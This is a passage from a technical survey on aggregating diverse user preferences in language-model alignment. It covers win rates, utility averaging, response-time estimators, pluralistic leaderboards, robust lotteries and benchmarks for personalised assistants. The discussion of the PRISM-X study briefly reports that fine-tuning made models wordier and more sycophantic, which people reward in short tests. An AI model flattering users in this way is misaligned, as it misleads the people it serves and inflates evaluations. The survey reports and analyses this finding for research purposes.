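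The proof excludes some popular alternatives, such as maximising the utility of the worst-off group. In the example, the lowest utility is 0.1 under A and 0.5 under B, so B is best by that rule. If the developer adds 0.5 to both of the smaller group's utilities, the lowest utilities become 0.55 under A and 0.5 under B, so A becomes best, even though B's lead in average utility stays at 0.205. This is a good reason not to apply the worst-off rule to utilities inferred from choices, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong where a developer has some other way to tell how well off each group is.

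The argument also assumes that one unit of utility means the same for every user, which defenders of win rates doubt. A user's log-odds equal β times the difference in utility, so a user whose log-odds are far from zero may care a lot or may just make few mistakes. Suppose that the larger group has β = 5 but the smaller group is much more careful, with β = 100. The smaller group's log-odds of −4 would then reflect a utility difference of only 0.04, and A would have the higher average utility by 0.023. All the choice probabilities would be the same as before, so even a complete record of every user's choices would not show which description was true.

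In social choice theory, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no voting procedure based on rankings alone meets a short list of reasonable conditions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) explains that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers traced this impossibility in 1977 to the premise that utilities can't be compared between people. Once some comparison is allowed, averaging utilities becomes a consistent option. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also defends averaging, as a consequence of widely accepted axioms, though it notes that this result concerns preferences over gambles, whereas its own utilities describe outcomes that are certain.

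Asking users directly how much they care gives them a reason to exaggerate. If the larger group reported values of 0.85 and 0.50 instead of 0.55 and 0.50, A would have the higher average, and a developer could not easily tell exaggeration from strong feeling. Forcing everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 1 prevents the most extreme exaggeration, but it gives a person who is nearly indifferent to all the answers the same range as someone with a great deal at stake.

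These are serious objections to a precise average, but a developer often needs only a rough one. In the 70/30 example, B stays ahead unless a unit on the smaller group's scale is worth less than about a seventh of a unit on the larger group's. So a developer who thinks the scales might differ by a factor of two or three can still be confident that B is better on average. If the averages were 0.50 and 0.52, the same uncertainty would make it unclear which was better, and a majority vote would be easier to defend.

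### What richer feedback can recover

A little more data can recover much of the information missing from single comparisons. If each user independently judges the same pair twice, the three populations with a 40% win rate differ in how often users repeat their choice. With β = 5, users choose the same way both times in 64% of cases in the first population, 52% in the second and 82% in the third. In practice, people would remember their first choice, so developers would use two different pairs and infer the link between them.

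Where two comparisons per user are enough to recover the mix of opinions, a developer can pursue aims other than average utility. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half of users 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a developer who multiplies utilities instead of adding them will prefer the first response, because 2 × 2 is greater than 3 × 1. One comparison per user doesn't give enough information to make that choice. Halpern and colleagues also describe work in which users pick the best of three responses, which identifies the distribution of utilities almost completely under suitable assumptions. Unlike separate pairs from different users, a choice among three shows how one user's opinions of several responses are related.

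Shirali and colleagues use paired judgements to correct DPO. Two judgements from the same person allow the developer to estimate how much users' utility differences vary. The corrected method predicts a win rate of approximately

σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V

where m is the average of β(u_A − u_B) over users, V is its variance and σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends at m. In the 70/30 example with β = 5, the correction raises the predicted win rate from 26% to 44%, much closer to the true 40%. With β = 50 it fails badly, predicting less than 1% when the true figure is 65%, because the approximation assumes that users don't differ too much.

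If one user of every type judges each pair, Shirali and colleagues can train a policy that approaches the best average reward as the data grow, but only by discarding every pair on which the types disagree. They prove that no direct method can use the discarded pairs and still reach the right answer. The remaining pairs contain enough information because of a property of the logistic formula. For two equally common types, the odds that both pick A rather than both picking B are the product of the two types' individual odds, so the logarithm of those odds is the sum of the types' log-odds. With the utilities in the example and β = 5, the two types would disagree on 56% of comparisons. A developer who wants to use all the data has to train separate reward models, which requires more training and storage.

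The time a person takes to choose could supply the missing information without any record of who they are. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) draws on extensive psychological research finding that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options and the running total drifts towards the one they value more, at a speed v equal to the difference in utility. They choose when the total reaches an upper boundary b or a lower boundary −b. If response times are ignored, the model's choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 2b.

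The average time to reach a boundary is (b/v)·tanh(bv). In the 70/30 example with β = 5, people in the larger group would take about twice as long to choose as people in the smaller group. With β = 50, they would take nearly 14 times as long. As β increases, response times therefore become more informative about strength of preference while choices become less informative about it.

Echenique and colleagues use this to estimate average utility from only one timed choice per anonymous user. They count each choice as +1 for A or −1 for B and multiply it by a weight that depends on how long it took. Very fast choices get a weight of roughly b/t − 1/b, where t is the response time and b is the boundary, and the weight of very slow choices falls towards zero. They prove that the average of these weighted choices equals the difference in average utility between A and B, whatever the mix of users.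 The value of b is unknown, but they can estimate it from the frequency of extremely fast responses. With unlimited data the distortion falls to 1, which is below the lower bound for methods that use choices alone.

Their test on human data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward on the same day and a larger one up to a year later. The researchers estimated the average preference from anonymous samples and compared it with the average of the participants' individual estimates. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity was 0.998 with response times and between 0.993 and 0.994 without them. Adding response times thus reduced the angular error from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. The improvement was small partly because choices alone already came close in this task. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reaches a related theoretical result, that choices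 alone are not always enough for a model to adapt to an unfamiliar type of user from a few examples, and that adding response times solves this problem.

Decisions between chatbot answers are harder to time than choices between two sums of money because much of the time goes into reading, and Echenique and colleagues need an adjustment to separate the two. Their main results also assume that everyone has the same boundary, which amounts to assuming the same β. A cautious user who cares a great deal might take as long as a hasty one who hardly cares. A fluent reader might gather evidence faster, and so appear to have stronger preferences than someone reading in a second language. Inferring strength of preference from response times therefore still requires an assumption about how to compare people, although researchers can test parts of it by timing the same person on many choices. The standard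 datasets for training language models don't yet include response times, so nobody has been able to run the method on them.

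## Who is left out by a high win rate

A win rate doesn't show how much users care or which users lose out. A 60% win rate may mean that every user prefers the model's responses 60% of the time, or that 60% of users always prefer them and the other 40% would be better off with the opponent.

To tell these cases apart, a tester needs a win rate for each group of users. If group g makes up a share s_g of users and W_g is the win rate among its members, the overall win rate is

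W = Σ_g s_g · W_g

A high overall win rate rules out a low win rate within a large group, but not within a small one. If the overall win rate is W, the lowest possible win rate within a group that makes up a share s of the raters is (W − (1 − s))/s, or zero if that is negative. People preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, so any group containing half of the raters must have preferred it at least 70% of the time. A group containing 15% of them could have preferred GPT-3 every time.

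### Two populations with the same pairwise results

A complete table of head-to-head results doesn't settle the matter either. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, compare two populations that rank six models, A to F:

| Population | Share of users | Rankings, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Polarised | 60% | ABCDEF |
| Polarised | 40% | FEDCBA |
| Mixed | 10% each | ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB |

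In both populations, each model beats every model later in the alphabet by exactly 60% to 40%. A Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks the models A, B, C, D, E, F in both cases. Borda scores and maximal lotteries are also the same for both populations, because they are calculated from the same pairwise results.

Suppose users try the top three models and keep the one they like best. In the mixed population, every user finds their favourite, which is A for 50% of users, B for 30% and C for 20%. In the polarised population, 40% of users like A, B and C least. Their favourite is F, which they never try because it comes last on the leaderboard. F also comes last in the mixed population, but there it is everyone's fourth choice, so no user is worse off for not trying it.

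### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues want a leaderboard that would move F up in the polarised population. They adapt a condition called local stability from research on electing committees. The top k models are locally stable if, for every model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k of them. The idea is that a group with more than 1/k of the users has a fair claim to one of the k places.

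In the polarised population, 40% of users prefer F to all of A, B and C. That is more than a third of users, so the top three are not locally stable. The top two are locally stable because 40% is less than half. A ranking that began with A and F would be locally stable at every length, because every user's favourite would be in the top two.

Checking this condition takes several comparisons per person, because a tester has to know whether the same person prefers F to A, to B and to C. The proposed method needs roughly k comparisons from each user, times a logarithmic factor. It fills about half of the k places with models chosen to serve many users well, sets those users aside, and repeats this with the remaining places and users. Each round leaves half as many places but only about a quarter as many users, so later rounds have more places per user.

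When the method chooses k models, it guarantees, up to a small error, that no more than 16/k of users prefer any one excluded model to all the chosen ones. To produce a full ranking, it combines lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on models, which weakens the bound to about 64/k. For a list of 64 or fewer models, that bound is at least 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The argument for using the method on a real leaderboard therefore depends on how it performs in tests.

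The method chooses each pair based on earlier answers, so it can't run on votes that a platform has already collected. Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users instead. They took the top 20 models in a 2025 release of LMArena votes and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated user's ranking was a random variation on the ranking for one category.

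With little scatter, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test at lengths four and five, because more than a quarter of the simulated users preferred some excluded model to all of the top four, and more than a fifth preferred one to all of the top five. With moderate scatter, it failed only at length five. With heavy scatter, it passed at every length because no large camps remained. Two versions of the new method passed at every length and level of scatter.

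These camps are divided by task, so someone who writes code in the morning and poetry in the evening would count as two users. A separate leaderboard for each task might serve that person just as well. The simulation shows that an overall ranking built from realistic category rankings can leave out a fifth of users, but it doesn't measure how many of Arena's actual visitors are left out.

### Robust lotteries

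If the tester knows which group each voter belongs to, there is a more direct approach. A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against any opponent in the population as a whole, but it may do far worse in some groups. Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which is the mix of models p with the highest guaranteed win rate in its worst group:

max_p min_g min_q W_g(p, q)

Here q is any opposing mix. The result cannot exceed 50%, because q can equal p, and a mix wins exactly half the time against itself in every group. It reaches 50% only if a single mix is unbeaten in every group.

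Suppose that 60% of users always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer B. The maximal lottery always gives A, so its win rate against B is 0% in the smaller group. If a mix gives A with probability a, its lowest win rate is a/2 in the larger group and (1 − a)/2 in the smaller one. The best compromise is to give each answer half the time, which guarantees a win rate of at least 25% in both groups, but over all users this even mix wins only 45% of comparisons with A.

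The even mix would still be the robust lottery if the smaller group made up only 1% of users. Half of all responses would then be unwanted, so that one user in a hundred didn't always get the wrong one. Khalaf and colleagues therefore add an adjustable limit on how far the groups' shares may move from their measured values. If at most 10 percentage points can shift from one group to another, the 99% majority never falls below 89%, and the lottery goes back to always giving A. If the groups are 60% and 40%, a limit above 10 points lets the minority become a majority, so the lottery starts to give the minority's preferred response some of the time. Whoever chooses the limit decides how small a group can be before its preference stops affecting the lottery.

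Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 37,109 LMArena votes from 2025, covering 23 models. The data contained no information about voters except the language of their prompts, so the researchers grouped the votes into English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery also gave some to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes not used for fitting, making the lottery more robust raised its win rate in the worst-served language group and modestly lowered it in the best-served ones. The pattern was similar when the researchers grouped voters by ethnicity in HUMAINE, a dataset that records voters' backgrounds.

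### Small groups and noisy win rates

English accounts for 26,172 of the votes and Chinese for 2,565. Twenty-three models make 253 pairs, so each pair has on average about 103 English votes and 10 Chinese votes. For an evenly matched pair, the standard error of its win rate would be about 5 percentage points in English and 16 in Chinese.

Some of the clearest disagreements between language groups rest on very few votes. Of all 253 model pairs, the groups disagreed most about Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4. English voters preferred Opus and the other three groups preferred Gemini, but those three majorities came from 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese votes. Chance alone would produce some reversals in samples this small, and this pair was chosen because its result varied most.

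Reporting the lowest of several noisy win rates also exaggerates how badly the worst-off group is served. If a model's true win rate were 50% in each of four groups and each estimate had a standard error of 5 points, the lowest estimate would average about 45%. A tester who searched through dozens of groups would almost certainly find one that seemed badly served. Held-out votes can check for this, and here they favour the robust lottery. The ordinary lottery's overall win rate was about 6 points lower on held-out votes than on the votes used to fit it, while the most robust version's was about 2 points lower.

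Language may also be the wrong way to divide users. A model may lose in Polish only because it writes poor Polish, in which case Polish speakers agree with each other and better training would solve the problem. English speakers who want brisk replies are grouped with English speakers who want gentle ones, so the lottery can serve either camp poorly without affecting any win rate it is meant to protect. A worst-group win rate covers only the groups that somebody thought to define and could identify in the data.

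### Different answers for different groups

A robust lottery still gives everyone the same mix. If an assistant can see which groups a user belongs to, it can give different groups different answers. For this case, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that extends Nash learning's guarantee for a whole population to each group on a list drawn up in advance.

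Training a separate policy for each group is not enough when groups overlap, because a user who is over 60, a parent and a beginner can still receive only one answer. Training one for every combination would split the data too thinly, since ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one mix of answers for each group. A user receives a weighted average of the mixes for their groups, and their vote then updates all of those mixes. Over time, the weights shift towards the mixes that do best.

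With enough data, no fixed mix can beat the resulting policy by more than a small margin in any listed group. A group's distortion measures how far its average utility can fall short of the best fixed mix for that group. If users' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the same choice sharpness β, each group's distortion has the same upper bound as Nash learning's distortion, about 2.5 when β = 5. A group's distortion approaches 1 if almost everyone in it shares a favourite answer and the limit on drift from the reference policy allows the assistant to give that answer.

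All this takes only one comparison per user. Adding groups to the list requires little extra data, because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But a developer needs about ten times as many users in total to reach the same accuracy for a group with 1% of users as for one with 10%.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the new method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, which let them calculate average utility directly. They considered the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The learner saw one simulated choice per person. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with Nash learning, and 1.12 when all four coffees were served equally often with no training. Nash learning did worse than no training on this measure because it raised average utility for the population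 but lowered it for several of the groups.

In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with the new method, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 with an equal mix, which often gave one of two factually wrong answers. The method did well in both tests, but this one used synthetic users, and in the first the researchers chose the groups after seeing the coffee data.

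### Answers in proportion to their supporters

An assistant with no information about groups can still try to give each answer in rough proportion to the share of users who rank it first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this population-proportional alignment in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. If 60% of users want A and 40% want B, the assistant gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Without a drift penalty, standard RLHF and Nash learning would always give A.

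With more than two answers, pairwise results don't show what share of users rank each one first. F has the same win rates in both populations, but it is the favourite of 40% of the polarised population and of nobody in the mixed one. Kim and colleagues instead use an answer's lowest head-to-head win rate as an upper bound on that share, since anyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every rival. Their policy gives each answer a probability proportional to this bound.

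In the six-model example, the bound is 60% for A and 40% for each of the others. If the six models were answers instead, A would appear 23% of the time and each of the others about 15%. In the polarised population, F's supporters would now sometimes see their favourite, but far less often than their share of the population warrants. In the mixed population, 46% of responses would be D, E or F, which nobody ranks first.

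The method partly protects against tactical voting. A group that misreports its ranking can't push its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2, where w is the group's share of users. A group with 40% of users could therefore get its favourite at most 70% of the time. Under standard RLHF or Nash learning, a minority can sometimes raise its favourite's probability to 100% by voting tactically.

Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both be proportional and always choose the majority's answer. Their method has a setting that moves the policy from one aim towards the other. On rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, the most proportional version won 60% of comparisons with an opponent that picked films at random. Each film's share of that version's choices was at least 0.49 times its share of first-place rankings. RLHF won 78% and Nash learning 77%, but both left out some people's favourite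 films.

The trade-off between win rate and proportionality varied when the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. On questions about favourite colours, with simulated users, the most proportional version had a win rate of 62% against the original model, compared with 86% for DPO. In a test of preferences about writing style, the figures were 84.0% and 84.8%, and the version with the lower win rate was also more proportional. The researchers attribute the smaller trade-off mostly to noise, because another language model had to label the style of each response.

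Giving the minority its answer more often means giving the majority its answer less often. With two answers and a 60–40 split, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Larger group gets its favourite | Smaller group gets its favourite | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Proportional mix | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Robust lottery | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Always giving the majority's preferred answer is best by the simplest measure, the share of responses that match what the user wanted. Giving each group's preferred answer some of the time is easier to defend when never getting the preferred answer is disproportionately worse than sometimes missing it. For example, a user might tolerate an occasional unwanted style but abandon an assistant that never used the right one. A mix could also be better if the minority cares much more about which answer it gets.

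### Letting users choose between assistants

If one assistant always gave A, another always gave B, and users could choose between them, everyone could get the answer they prefer. Chatbot users can already switch between companies' products, so a model that suits only 40% of people may still be valuable, even though it loses most comparisons.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when a choice of assistants serves a user well even though none of the companies behind them shares the user's aims. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the companies' utilities comes close to the user's own. In symbols,

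| Σ_i w_i · U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

for every action a that the user might take and every state of the world y. U_i is company i's utility, u is the user's, the weights w_i are non-negative and add up to one, and c is a constant.

In one example, a doctor consults assistants built by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drugs, so no single assistant is trustworthy. But if every relevant drug company offers one, these biases cancel out in the average, because each company gains sales at the others' expense.

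In the simplest version of the model, companies first commit to how their assistants will behave. The user then evaluates all the assistants and uses only the best one. Collina and colleagues prove that in any Nash equilibrium between the companies, the user's utility is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned assistant would provide.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the user did worse than this. Any company could then win the user over by offering the perfectly aligned assistant. Since the market is in equilibrium, no company would gain from doing so, so every company does at least as well under the current outcome as under perfect alignment. The same is true of any weighted average of their utilities. But one such average is within ε of the user's utility, up to a constant, so the user can't be more than 2ε worse off than under perfect alignment.

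Companies with opposing biases also need to take one another into account. In another example, a judge hears from a prosecutor who wants convictions and a defence lawyer who wants acquittals, and the sum of their utilities equals the judge's. A correct verdict is worth 2 to the judge and a wrong one 1. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the judge averages 1.67. If they take each other into account, the judge gets 2 in every equilibrium.

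Collina and colleagues also tested whether weighted averages fit people better than single models do. They had a language model rate films under 100 differently worded prompts and compared the results with average human ratings. The best weighted combination had about 75% less error than the best single prompt. On opinion polls, combinations of up to nine models generally matched individual respondents' answers better than any one model did. In small simulated markets of up to six companies, the user always did at least as well as the theorem guaranteed, and usually did much better once a second company was added.

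The theorem makes the strong assumption that the user evaluates every assistant accurately and then makes the best possible use of the chosen one. It also covers only a single user, or many users with the same utility. Collina and colleagues suggest that one set of assistants might serve many different users, but leave this open. For that to work, the condition would at least have to hold for each user. If every company prefers long answers, no weighted average of their utilities will favour short ones, so the theorem gives no guarantee to a user who wants brevity.

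The companies in this model care about what the user does, not how many users they attract. Suppose instead that they compete for users in the 60–40 population, and that companies with the same answer share its supporters equally. With two companies, both will offer A, because a company that switched to B would fall from 50% of users to 40%. With three, one gains by switching, since 40% is more than a third. In a market of k companies, a minority can expect its own assistant only if it makes up more than 1/k of users, the same threshold as in local stability. A group with 10% of users would need at least eleven companies.

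## Using win rate to evaluate personalised assistants

A group with 10% of users wouldn't need a market of eleven companies if one assistant gave different people different answers. Guan and colleagues describe such an assistant as a personalised policy, which chooses a response from what it knows about the user as well as from the conversation. If h_u stands for that knowledge, such as user u's past chats or a written profile, the win rate against a generic opponent is

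W = E_x E_u E_{y ~ π(·|x, h_u), y′ ~ π′(·|x)} [ P(u prefers y to y′ | x) ]

A personalised assistant writes for a particular user u, and u also picks the winner. With two generic assistants, a tester can show the same pair of answers to any rater, as in the InstructGPT paper. A personalised answer must be judged by the person it was written for, or by somebody who applies that person's preferences.

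Suppose half of users want short answers, half want long ones, and an assistant gives each user the right length. Over the whole population, half of its answers are short, as are half of the answers from an assistant that picks the length by tossing a coin. If strangers judged the answers by their own tastes, both assistants would have the same win rate against any opponent.

### Why perfect personalisation may score only 75%

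The users now judge for themselves, and the opponent always gives short answers. The assistant guesses each user's type correctly with probability q. When both answers have the same length, the user has no preference and the comparison is a tie.

| | Assistant guesses right | Assistant guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User wants short | Tie | Loss |
| User wants long | Win | Tie |

With ties counted as half, the win rate is q/2 among users who want short answers and (1 + q)/2 among users who want long ones. The average is

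W = 0.25 + 0.5q

If ties count as half a win, an assistant that guesses at random scores 50%, one that is right 80% of the time scores 65%, and one that is always right scores only 75%. The opponent already gives half of users what they want, so the assistant can at best tie for those users. If the tester discards ties, the win rate is simply q, the share of users the assistant judges correctly, and a perfect assistant scores 100%. A 75% win rate could therefore describe a perfect assistant if ties count as half a win, or one that misjudges a quarter of its users if the tester discards ties.

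The highest win rate a personalised assistant can reach depends on how many users its opponent suits. If the opponent always answers short, a share s of users want short answers, and the assistant guesses each user's preference correctly with probability q, then its win rate, counting ties as half a win, is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − s). This cannot exceed 1 − s/2. When 90% of users want short answers, perfect personalisation scores 55%, and an assistant that guesses right 80% of the time scores 45%. The second assistant loses even though it adapts to its users, because always answering short is right 90% of the time.

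At the other extreme, win rate can reach 100% when the test has a single user whom the opponent never suits. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the follow-up messages of a simulated user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly replies. The model's win rate against its starting version passed 85% after 50 interactions and 95% after 200. These results are impressive for that user, but they are not comparable with a 70% win rate in a mixed population, where many people may already like the starting version's style.

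### Telling adaptation from better answers

In a user study for *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants preferred the personalised response to a non-personalised one in 62% of comparisons. If the participants resembled the users in the short/long example, the assistant would have guessed their preferences correctly 74% of the time. But a generic assistant could also win 62% of comparisons by writing better.

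The same problem arises at 75%. Each of the following assistants has that win rate against the opponent that always answers short:

| Assistant | Users who want short | Users who want long | All users | All users, with a random user's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the right length | 50% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Always short, but better written | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always long, and so well written that users who want short answers are indifferent | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% |

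Separate win rates for the two types of user show that the second assistant isn't really adapting to users, but they don't reveal this about the third. The last column distinguishes real adaptation from both. If an assistant that really adapts receives the profile of a randomly chosen user, its guesses about the actual user are right only half the time and its gain disappears, whereas a gain from generic improvement remains.

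Another control is a generic model trained on the same data. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested one with real people. They invited back 530 participants from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model
- a Llama model with a written description of the participant in its instructions
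- a Llama model fine-tuned on everybody's earlier ratings
- a Llama model fine-tuned on the same ratings, with a learned code for each participant

Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the individually tuned model did only marginally better than the one tuned on pooled ratings. If Kirk and colleagues had compared the individually tuned model only with ordinary Llama, they could have credited personalisation with a gain that came mostly from general fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made the models wordier and more sycophantic, which people tend to reward in a short test. Individual preferences may still matter more than the small margin suggests, since the original 1,500 participants had supplied only about 46 ratings each, and those were two years old.

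Evaluating an assistant that picks from several drafts requires a further control, because best-of-N sampling raises a win rate by itself. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used 115,396 Arena votes to estimate how much people value accuracy, length, tables, links and other features, and how widely their tastes vary. They then simulated 1,000 users and two routers, which choose one of ten models' responses to each prompt. They compared each router with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user.

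A router that knew only the prompt and the responses had a predicted win rate of 54%, and one that also knew the user's tastes had 65%. Against each other, the second won 62% of the time. When both chose among ten responses from Gemini alone, their win rates were 56% and 61%. Much of the 65% therefore came from having ten responses to choose from, although the router that knew the user's tastes gained more from the choice. For that router, choosing among ten different models beat choosing among ten Gemini responses 55% of the time.

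These are predictions from a fitted model, not new votes. Fradkin and colleagues also treated every vote as coming from a different person, so some of the estimated differences between users may be individual users' tastes changing from vote to vote.

### The APM benchmark

Both kinds of control fail if the judge responds to the appearance of personalisation. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told Qwen-3.5-27B to write as though it knew the user well, but gave it no information about any user. A second language model rated its responses to 100 prompts for personalisation on a scale of 1 to 10. Compared with ordinary responses from the same model, the average personalisation rating rose from 1.90 to 8.89, while the rating for overall quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46.

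Giving the judge a randomly chosen persona to check against reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The average still rose from 0.81 to 1.78, though the starting figure is oddly below the bottom of the stated scale. The judge also gave a much weaker model personalisation ratings 16–30% below Qwen-3.5-27B's ordinary ratings, although neither model knew anything about the user.

Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM) is a benchmark that avoids asking a judge whether a response is personalised. Each simulated user has one or two traits that show in their writing, such as enthusiasm or anxiety, and hidden preferences about response style. A random table links traits to preferences, so enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers in one run and answers that avoid persuasion in the next.

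In symbols, a_u lists user u's traits, the random table is a matrix C, and the user's preferences are p_u = C·a_u. The judge rates how strongly a response y shows each style j, for example how casual it is, without knowing what the user wants. If J_j(y) is that rating, the response's score for this user is

r(u, y) = Σ_j p_{u,j} · J_j(y)

A positive p_{u,j} means that the user wants style j, and a negative one means that they want to avoid it.

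Spohn and colleagues prove that if every set of user preferences is as likely as its exact opposite, an assistant that ignores the user's history has a win rate of exactly 50% against another such assistant, however biased the judge is. The difference between the two responses' scores is S = p_u · d, where p_u represents the user's preferences and d lists the differences between the judge's ratings of the responses. A bias towards persuasive writing, for example, affects d, but S is still as likely to be positive as negative, so each response wins equally often.

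The proof requires C to be independent of the users' traits, the prompts and the responses. For any given traits, the preferences p_u and −p_u must be equally likely, and ties must count as half a win. If we know only that the entries of C average zero, then the proof guarantees only that the average score is zero. For example, a preference for casual answers could be +3 in a quarter of the random tables and −1 in the rest. Its average is zero, but the more casual of two otherwise identical answers would win only 25% of the time.

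An assistant that reads the user's history but has had no feedback under the current table also scores 50%, because its responses are still independent of C. The design removes credit for stereotypes, as intended, but also for true associations. If people who write tersely usually want terse answers, an assistant that used this fact would please more real users and still score 50%. APM therefore measures how well a method learns unfamiliar preferences from feedback, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would do with the preferences people actually have.

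The benchmark let each method learn from the scores of 4,000 simulated users, then tested it on 1,000 others with two earlier prompts from each. Three kinds of method took part:

- Routing trains a small classifier to read a user's history and predict their strongest preference. The assistant then receives an instruction such as "be persuasive".
- Retrieval finds the three most similar training users and shows the assistant either the responses they liked and disliked or a summary of their preferences.
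- Prompt optimisation compresses the history into a learned vector that precedes the user's prompt, and trains the model with DPO to use it.

The results are ratios of wins to losses against the non-personalised model, with ties left out. They are averages over ten random tables, for users with one trait:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.01 | 1.04 |
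| Retrieval of example responses | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Retrieval of summaries | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Prompt optimisation | 1.00 | – |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Routing with the true preference supplied | 1.64 | 2.88 |

A ratio of 1.79 means routing won for about 64% of the users whose comparison had a winner. Counting each tie as half a win would bring that figure closer to 50%. Retrieval helped a little with the larger model but not with the smaller one, and prompt optimisation had no effect. Routing improved with more data. On Qwen, the ratio rose from 1.23 with 500 training users to 1.79 with 4,000, and from 1.52 with one earlier prompt per user to 2.21 with four.

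An assistant that received the user's strongest preference still lost about a quarter of the comparisons that had a winner. Spohn and colleagues point out that a short factual question leaves little room for style, and that a generic response sometimes matches a user's preference by chance. So even on this benchmark, an assistant with complete information about its users would fall well short of winning every comparison.

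Routing also lowered Qwen's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by 14.1 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. Its win rate doesn't include these losses.

### Whether each user has a different ranking

Personalisation is most useful if people disagree about which model is best. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, looked for such disagreement in an early set of Chatbot Arena data. They selected the 115 people (out of 13,383) who had voted at least 25 times, ranked 20 models separately for each person, and compared each ranking with the global one.

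Gârbacea and colleagues used the Spearman correlation to measure how closely each user's ranking of models matched the global ranking. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The average across users was 0.43 with Elo ratings but 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores, where 57% of users were below 0.1. They conclude that the global ranking bears little resemblance to most people's preferences, so it would mislead them about which model to use.

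There is too little data per person to support that conclusion. These users submitted about 59 queries each on average. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so a typical user cast less than one vote for every three pairs. Each model appeared about six times per user, and a win rate from six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

Suppose all 115 people had identical preferences and the models' true average win rates had a standard deviation of 10 points. Win rates from six votes per model would then have a correlation of only about 0.44 with the true ones, close to the Elo result of 0.43. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation would be about 0.59, which would leave some room for real disagreement. Noise alone could therefore explain much, and perhaps all, of the gap between 0.43 and 1.

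The Bradley–Terry result looks even more like noise. Random rankings of 20 models would have correlations with a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with the observed 0.28. The random figure would be higher if a user had tried fewer models. Bradley–Terry scores are also unstable with so few votes, since a model that won its only two comparisons has no finite best-fitting score. If a user never compared models in one set with models in another, the two sets' scores have no common scale.

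Gârbacea and colleagues instead attribute the difference between the methods to Elo, which they think smooths individual preferences towards the global ranking. But each person's Elo ratings started from the same value for every model and changed only with that person's own votes, so they could match the global ranking only if those votes did. The 0.43 is therefore good evidence that people share some preferences, and the 0.04 is weak evidence against this.

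The reported confidence interval around the average Bradley–Terry correlation is narrow, from −0.01 to 0.10. It covers uncertainty about the average over users but doesn't correct for noise in each user's ranking, which lowers every correlation. A more informative check would split each person's votes in half and rank the models separately from each half. If a person's two rankings agreed with each other better than with other people's rankings, that would be evidence of stable personal preferences.

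In *Personalized Benchmarking*, neural networks that used people's topics and writing style predicted each user's Elo scores for the models with 35% less error than the average scores did, and their Bradley–Terry scores with 12% less. However, the test included only 18 users, and the researchers had chosen the networks' designs by their performance on those same users. Any effect of topic could also come from differences in people's tasks rather than their tastes.

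### How much data each user must supply

Most people cast far too few votes to produce a ranking of their own. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, note that Chatbot Arena's first 240,000 votes came from about 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. They study the more modest aim of ranking models by average utility over all users and tasks. Even with unlimited users, one comparison per user may not be enough, so they ask how many times the same user must compare the same two models on the same task.

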